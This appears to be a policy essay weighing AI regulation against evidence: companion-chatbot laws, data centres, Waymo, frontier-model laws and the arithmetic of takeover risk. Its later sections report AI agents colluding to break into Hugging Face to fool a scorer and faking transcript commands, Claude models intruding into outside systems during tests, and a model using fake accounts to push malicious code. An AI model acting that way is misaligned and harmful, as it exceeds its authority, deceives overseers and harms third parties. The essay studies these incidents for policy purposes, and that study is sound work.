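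That is enough to justify some of the laws. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. If a large operator spends $13 million a year to detect users in crisis and direct them to help, the benefit covers the cost if the measure prevents one of the tens of thousands of deaths expected among its users each year. The benefit of reminding users that the chatbot is not human is less clear. When Setzer was using Character.AI, it already displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up. Requiring such a reminder is easy after a tragedy and costs little, but it may have almost no effect.

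Tennessee's law is at the other extreme. According to Engine, which represents companies that would have to comply, the law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and allows damages of $150,000. Engine has a reason to read the law as broadly as possible. But if that reading is right, the law would remove the possible benefits of chatbots along with the harm, without evidence that the harm is larger.

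### Data centres

Voters turned against data centres, which house the computers that run AI, in the elections of 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided with opponents in almost all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

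Alarm about data centres' water use is out of proportion to the amount they use nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17.5 billion gallons in 2023. American farmers draw that much for irrigation in less than four hours. The power plants that supplied the data centres used about twelve times as much, still less than two days of irrigation. Data centres have grown quickly since then, but even a fivefold increase would leave their direct use below one day's irrigation.

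Data centres can use a large share of a town's water even when their national total is small. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. A local vote may therefore respond to a real shortage, and a rule that depends on local conditions makes more sense than a national limit. Idaho's new law, which restricts where data centres can buy water for cooling, is one such rule.

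The evidence on electricity is more mixed. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, probably because the grid's large fixed costs were spread over more customers.

This stops working when supply runs short, so worry about bills is well founded in some places and not in others. The independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, calculated that demand from existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. That is nearly $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

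State legislators seem to have noticed the difference. Oklahoma's new law requires electricity companies to design charges so that data centres cover the cost of serving them. Alabama now reviews large electricity contracts, and Washington and Maine have withdrawn tax breaks. Brennen observes that for 15 years state laws on data centres had done little except grant such tax breaks, so some of the new laws reduce a subsidy without burdening data centres more than other businesses.

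Bans address the measured harm less well, because a company rejected by one town may build its data centre in the next, where it will draw on the same regional grid and may raise bills in both towns. But residents may also object to noise, generator pollution or the loss of farmland, and they gain little from a building that employs few people, so their votes can be reasonable even if the fear about water is exaggerated.

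### Driverless cars

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports these events alongside the company's safety record. Waymo's own analysis found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but an 82% reduction is so large that moderate errors in the comparison would not reverse it. An earlier study of insurance claims, which Waymo carried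 out with the insurer Swiss Re, also favored Waymo's cars.

The figure is much less informative about freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles must have been on other roads. The figure is also weak evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be involved in only about three over that distance, too few to measure a difference with any confidence.

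A car that drives into a closed construction site at freeway speed could kill several workers. The incidents also had what Slovic calls signal value. One human driver ignoring a police roadblock is little evidence about other drivers, but every car in Waymo's fleet runs similar software and may repeat the mistake. By the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one still lacked a fix.

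California's ban was therefore a reasonable response to a near miss. It was also narrow, because it left the cars on the streets where their record is best. It could still become a harmful mistake if it lasts too long. If the 82% figure also held on freeways, passengers who travelled with a human driver instead would face more than five times the risk of an injury crash per mile.

California had reacted to a more gruesome accident in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Waymo's competitor Cruise. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials believed the company had kept part of the video from them. General Motors, Cruise's owner, gave up on the service in December 2024. The accident alone was weak evidence of how often Cruise's cars crashed, but the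 missing video was better evidence of whether the state could trust the company's reports. The state has to rely on such reports to judge any driverless car.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether AI was responsible. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

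The suspicion is an example of the availability heuristic. After months of news about AI finding software flaws, AI came easily to mind as an explanation for any large computer failure. An incident database built from news stories could well record such a week as a surge in harm from AI.

There was an indirect connection to AI, however, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws it had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this repair work. A mistaken Y2K repair had similarly cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence in January 2000. If such repairs are the main danger, a rule against AI-driven attacks would not reduce it, but better testing of repairs would, whether or not AI had found the flaw.

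### What a count of laws measures

Counting AI laws gives each one the same weight. Oregon's law that only a person may use the title "nurse" counts as one, and so does Tennessee's felony. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws add only three to the total, although one of them may matter more than dozens of deepfake laws. If enforcing each of the 67 deepfake laws of 2025 cost $100,000 a year, and one frontier law cost each of five developers $3 million, the frontier law would cost more than twice as much as all the deepfake laws together.

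A tally of these laws cannot show that they are miscalibrated. Showing that states spend too much on deepfakes, for example, would require knowing what the laws cost to enforce, how many images they prevent, and what the same money could do about another problem, such as biased hiring software. Nobody has made this comparison. The tally also cannot show whether legislators would have addressed larger hazards if they had passed fewer laws on small ones.

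Defenders of narrow laws can reasonably argue that targeting visible harms has some advantages. A harm with an identifiable victim is easier to prove in court, and a rule about one product is easier to follow than a general duty to avoid discrimination. But complying with many narrow laws can be expensive, even if each one costs little. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, accepts that the states' proposals address legitimate concerns but complains that companies face different definitions and duties in each state. A chatbot company with customers in all twelve states that regulate companion chatbots has to compare twelve laws, which a small company may find harder than complying with any one of them.

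Counts are better at showing how attention shifts, provided they come from one tracker with one definition. Chatbot laws spread from two states to more than a dozen within a year, following widely reported deaths. That is too fast to result from a gradual accumulation of evidence about harm, which supports the view that vivid cases determine when legislators act and on what subject. Whether they act well depends on what each law requires, which differs greatly among the deepfake laws, Oklahoma's electricity charges and Tennessee's felony.

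## AI rules aimed at dramatic scenarios

A few AI laws address disasters that have never happened. California, New York and the European Union want companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to guard against AI that helps someone create a plague or that escapes human control. Critics think legislators have mistaken gripping stories for evidence. This criticism is harder to test than the complaint about deepfake laws, because there are no past victims to count.

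### The charge of overreaction

Critics say people find an AI takeover believable because it makes a good film, with a villain, a plot and an ending that anyone can picture. In their account, researchers and campaigners repeat the story, journalists pass it on, and politicians who doubt it risk looking reckless. Officials then write rules for a machine that doesn't exist. The public loses benefits it never sees, such as a drug that nobody discovers, as it did when reactors were cancelled. The rules also resemble those for GM crops, because they apply based on how a company made a product, whether or not it is dangerous.

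Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm backs many AI companies, is a prominent proponent of this view. In his post *Availability Cascades*, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's paper the most important he has found in 20 years. He concludes that people get worked up about whatever topic was in front of them when a cascade began, and that the topic's real importance is secondary. He doesn't mention AI in the post, but he made a similar argument about it in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called fear of AI a moral panic, spread partly by sincere believers and partly by companies that would gain from rules that keep out competitors. He also asked what observation would prove the fear wrong, and complained that believers had no good answer.

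Andreessen also writes that we can't judge whether a topic matters by the size of the cascade about it. If so, a surge of alarm about AI is not evidence that AI is either safe or dangerous.

One such surge began on 9 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a viral post that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk then soared, helped by company heads who called for slower development. Another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

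Critics answered within weeks. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argued that nobody knows how to build a machine too capable for people to control, and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. Newport dismissed the idea that AI will solve this problem by improving itself, calling it a trope from the 1960s. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety fears had "completely hijacked" policy debate, as they had about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development.

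There is now some evidence against Newport on self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined how far Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. AI that helps to build better AI is no longer just science fiction, though that doesn't mean superintelligence is near.

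Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies change the world, but slowly enough for people to stay in control without drastic policies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

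Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, now want more regulation than they did. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now see an urgent need for policies to prevent loss of control, and want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do. But they still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and they don't want takeover stories to shape regulation. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each one.

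### What the frontier laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

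New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. According to Orrick, its main elements are safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and penalties in the millions for repeat violations. The legislature first passed a stricter version, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to meet their existing duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must test for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and usually have to let outside experts test the model.

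| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign |
| Government approval before release | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |

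These rules are much lighter than those for reactors or GM crops, which regulators can block altogether. California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to document what they are doing about the danger and to be honest about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company argued for a stronger version of the law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The $500 million threshold spares most start-ups the heavier duties, so SB 53 is a poor tool for burdening rivals, which is the motive Andreessen would probably see in Anthropic's position.

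Whether even a light burden is worthwhile depends on which disasters one considers. If the American laws cost developers $100 million a year in total, and each death prevented is again valued at $13 million, the laws would have to prevent one 50-death incident every six and a half years to pay for themselves. If they could help prevent a plague that kills a million people, they would only need to cut its yearly chance by 1 in 130,000. The case for these laws therefore rests largely on the extreme scenarios that critics find hardest to believe. It also assumes that disclosure changes what companies do, since publishing a plan doesn't by itself prevent an incident.

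The comparison with nuclear power is fairer for stronger proposals. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and let the state sue those that failed to take reasonable care. A long pause in development would be far more burdensome, since everyone who might have used the better models would have to wait. Companies also take on some burdens voluntarily. Amodei lists Anthropic's strong biological safeguards among its commercially expensive decisions, and they presumably also block some biologists with harmless questions.

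Rules based on computing power are also blunt. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy* that interventions become blunter the further they are from the final use. A rule for developers covers a model's harmless uses, such as writing poems, as well as dangerous ones, such as the viruses it might help design. This matters less when developers only have to file a report than it would if the rule could stop a release.

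Dramatic scenarios may also have distorted SB 53's reporting rules. Of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that companies must report, three require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company could argue that it doesn't have to report many near misses under this definition. A proper report of the near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor could have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

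### Many steps and many routes

Adding steps to a story can make it seem more probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

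AI researchers seem to make the mistake of rating a specific scenario as more likely than a broader outcome that includes it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, led by Katja Grace, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This inconsistency is a good reason not to treat either figure as a measurement.

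An AI takeover story might have five steps: a company builds an AI that can plan better than people, the AI has goals that conflict with theirs, it hides those goals during testing, it gets access to enough computers or weapons, and nobody stops it in time. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Most people who hear the story told well would probably guess higher.

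There may be many routes to an AI catastrophe, and any one of them would be enough. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%), the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 27%. A sceptic who dismisses each route separately as unlikely may therefore underestimate the total risk.

However, the routes are unlikely to be independent. Most need the same first steps, because an AI that can't outplan people can't take over through the financial system or a laboratory. The last column of this table assumes that all ten routes share their first three steps and differ only in the last two.

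| Chance of each step | One route | Ten independent routes | Ten routes that share three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 27% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 98% | 51% |

If each step has a 50% chance, having the routes share three steps cuts the total probability by more than half. The chance assigned to each step matters much more: raising it from 30% to 80% increases the total for ten independent routes from 2% to 98%. People who disagree about AI catastrophe usually accept the arithmetic but disagree about these inputs. Those who think AI companies are careful and machines are easy to correct will choose lower numbers than those who think the opposite.

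Splitting an event into more steps can also easily make it look unlikely. Five steps with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of about 3%. If a critic divides them into ten and gives each 50%, the result falls to about 0.1%. That is a mistake if the later steps become nearly certain once the earlier ones have occurred. For instance, an AI able to outplan people would probably also be good at hiding things from them.

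Arguments that AI is safe also have several steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, with eight main claims. If safety required all eight to be true and each had an independent 95% chance, the argument would hold only 66% of the time. That figure is too low, because some of the claims protect against others being false. For example, the report claims that hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and also that the company would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. As with the takeover stories, the overall probability depends on whether one failure would make the others more likely.

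### What a laboratory trial found

Researchers have directly tested whether AI helps novices with one of the steps in engineering a plague. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

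Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn almost anyone into a virologist.

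The trial is weaker evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results showed signs of a smaller effect. In the AI group 69% of people grew cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

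An effect of that size could matter if enough people try. Suppose 100 people attempt to make a dangerous virus over a decade, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 10%. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, that rises to 13%, and if it multiplies each person's chance by 2.6, to 23%. Nobody knows how many people would try, and real attackers would also have to obtain materials and equipment, which the trial provided.

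Participants mostly had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and asked them questions, whereas current models can work for days on their own and use other software. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, which participants struggled with. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. But much of the difficulty lay in manual skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and better software helps less with those.

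Amodei says that Anthropic has since seen "concerning results" in trials of whether AI helps people with biological work, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. As head of the company, he has reasons to describe its models as both powerful and well guarded, and a blocked request doesn't show that the person could have carried out the plan. A cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company had missed an eleven-month gap in its filter for chemical and biological requests. No one is publicly known to have used the gap to make a weapon.

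There is also more precedent for engineered plagues than for AI takeovers. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918, so a virus can clearly kill on that scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s and failed largely because its members lacked the skill in biology. People still disagree about how much AI would help the next such group.

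### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents could exploit known software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation and retrieve a piece of data to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software.

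OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to ruin their own chances of success to run experiments for the group.

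Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. They didn't use them, because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and see that they had cheated. So they looked for information about the scorer, which they thought they might find at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers by uploading a malicious dataset, and eventually about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had never set up the scorer they were trying to fool, so a faked flag would have passed.

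Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Some also learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people, and did not try to disguise their reasoning, so investigators could follow what happened.

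The incident did little harm but made a dramatic story, which is a reason for suspicion. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress were demanding urgent action within weeks. Many computer security experts thought this missed the point, since OpenAI had failed to isolate its agents properly. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) compares the incident with the Morris worm, a program released by a student in 1988 that infected a tenth of the internet in a day. The authorities responded to that vivid event by setting up an emergency team for computer security, a modest and useful step that required no theory of machine goals.

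The setting was also very different from everyday use, such as an office worker asking AI to summarise a report. The agents had to break into software, some of them could not succeed honestly, and the main model was an especially persistent one that OpenAI had not released.

But OpenAI has identified six other such incidents, according to Azhar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other people's systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of a mistake in the setup.

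Anthropic's searches for such cases give some idea of how common they are. It first looked at about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million, or 2,500 times lower. The first rate is closer to what happens when a hacking test goes wrong, and the second to the rate across the company's testing and training. Even at the lower rate, a billion transcripts a year would contain about eight incidents. Neither rate accounts for incidents the searches missed, and the first search missed one.

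The break-in is therefore unrepresentative of ordinary AI use, but it is a much better guide to what persistent agents do when their task is broken and their isolation is weak. How much it should change anyone's view of a takeover depends on how surprising it was. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that agents will become much harder to control as they improve. Suppose also that such a break-in was 80% likely by mid-2026 if that were true, but 40% likely if companies were merely careless. The news should then raise the 10% to 18%. That is a real change but not proof, because carelessness also explains the incident fairly well.

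The break-in also shows that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can be misleading. Before July, a sceptic could have said that agents would have to find a way to communicate, cooperate in the hundreds, find a password, find a flaw, get into the servers and keep going for days. If each of these six steps had a 50% chance, the chance of all six would be less than 2%. But 50% was a poor estimate, because the agents had good reason to keep trying until each step worked.

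### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

Anthropic has become slightly more worried about misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low".

METR reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

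An outside group that takes AI catastrophe very seriously assessed one of the leading companies and did not find an emergency, which is evidence against the view that disaster is imminent. But if the risk is low because models lack ability, it should rise as models improve, unless safeguards improve too. A rule requiring companies to publish such assessments suits that situation better than a ban or no rule.

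The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### When there is no record

No AI has ever taken over anything important, as critics point out, but the absence of a rare catastrophe so far is weak evidence that it won't happen. The evidence is even weaker for AI, because the systems people fear would be more capable than any built so far.

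Critics reasonably object that if the lack of a record never counts against a fear, the same reasoning can defend any fear, including that of an invasion by hostile aliens. People defended the claim that a single GM plant might ruin the world's ecosystems in the same way. Andreessen's question about what would prove the fear about AI wrong deserves a reply.

One reply is to consider each step of the story separately. People have now seen AI agents cooperate against instructions, break into computers and tamper with records, though never to gain power over anyone, whereas nobody has seen any part of an alien invasion. These observations make some steps more probable but don't change the probability of others, such as an AI developing lasting goals of its own.

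Kapoor and Narayanan draw a more reassuring lesson from the same events. Their continuity hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour appears while agents are still "far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding what they have done. Society then has time to react, as it did fiercely after July. A large disaster without smaller ones before it would refute the hypothesis. But early warnings help only if somebody acts on them. By OpenAI's account, its agents had been using forbidden message boards during training since May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

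Some findings would favour one side much more than the other:

| Question | Finding that would support fear of losing control | Finding that would support the sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do newer models behave well when they can't tell that they are in a test? | Good behaviour disappears | Good behaviour continues |
| Does proper isolation stop these incidents? | Better agents keep finding ways out | Incidents nearly cease |
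| Whom do agents deceive? | Increasingly, the people supervising them | Only automated scorers |
| Do novices with current models make more progress in the laboratory? | Many more finish the whole process | Results stay close to those of 2025 |

During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The problem is shrinking if the cause is better training, but the results offer no reassurance if the newer models have just learned to recognise a test.

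The laboratory trial would be the easiest to repeat, though it would have to be larger. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

Finding out why agents misbehave is harder. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace incidents back to the training that caused them, and to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's investigation of the July break-in did neither. METR's researchers could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

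## Whether concern about one AI hazard displaces concern about another

Critics who think lawmakers fixate on deepfakes and critics who think they fixate on extinction often both assume that concern for one hazard comes at the expense of another. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument and cites the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Some people who fear extinction complain instead that disputes about bias and chatbots have drawn effort away from the one problem that could kill everyone.

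### What might run short

Public worry, media space, legislative time and research money might all be scarce, but not to the same degree.

A person who begins to fear engineered plagues could still fear job losses as much as before. Some psychologists have proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so that a new fear displaces an old one. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues examined this during the Covid pandemic and found that people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

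Media space is scarcer, at least for a few weeks. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about AI a month, 60 of them about present harms, and a scare adds 40 about extinction. If the editors keep the number of AI articles at 100 by cutting the original 100 evenly, they lose 24 of the articles about present harms. If they take the space from sport and celebrity news instead, they keep all 60.

Legislative time is also limited, but a new AI bill doesn't necessarily displace another. American state legislators introduce more than 100,000 bills a year, and only about 1,200 of those introduced in 2025 concerned AI. If a new bill displaced another at random, the displaced bill would be about AI roughly 1% of the time. The true figure must be higher, because AI bills compete for the same committees and the few staff who understand AI.

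Each funder has a limited research budget, but funders have different goals. A foundation that exists to fight discrimination would not have paid for research on AI takeovers anyway.

A vivid hazard can also increase the total effort devoted to AI hazards. Suppose a government splits 100 units of effort evenly between a vivid AI hazard and a dull one. A scare then raises the total to 150 units, and the vivid hazard takes 60% of them. The dull hazard's share falls from 50% to 40%, which looks like displacement if only shares are compared, but the effort devoted to it rises from 50 units to 60.

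### Stories about extinction and worry about other harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether the distraction argument holds for public worry, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

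Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

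The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
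| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the adjustment, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The best evidence for distraction is the May fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which only just missed the threshold after the adjustment. The fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

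Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity, so they may have understood "impact" more loosely.

The experiments also left out some of the competition for limited attention that the distraction argument is about. Because the control group read nothing, the extinction stories did not replace any other story, whereas in a newspaper they might replace a report on biased hiring software. Participants rated each hazard separately, so they could rate them all highly. They also answered after reading five headlines once, so the experiments did not measure the effect of years of coverage. Hoes makes a more modest claim than the paper's title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*,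 saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones.

The largest gap concerns legislatures. Legislators choose what to discuss partly on the advice of experts, company heads and lobbyists, so their priorities could shift even if voters' priorities did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for agenda-setting, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

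Hoes and Gilardi's hypothesis ran in one direction only. Their result does not imply that stories about deepfakes leave fear of catastrophe unchanged.

### Which hazards move people to act

People may worry about a hazard without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which AI hazards would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages with 1,063 people, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages was the most compelling and which was the least.

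Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, whose results were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people did not reject every dramatic scenario.

Making people choose separates the themes more clearly than asking for ratings, but it yields only relative scores, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

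Extinction also ranked last in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, run by the research group Social Change Lab and published in March 2026, but environmental harms ranked first and jobs came in the middle. The low ranking of extinction therefore looks more reliable than the high ranking of jobs. Even in the American study, people in discussion groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own prospects as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

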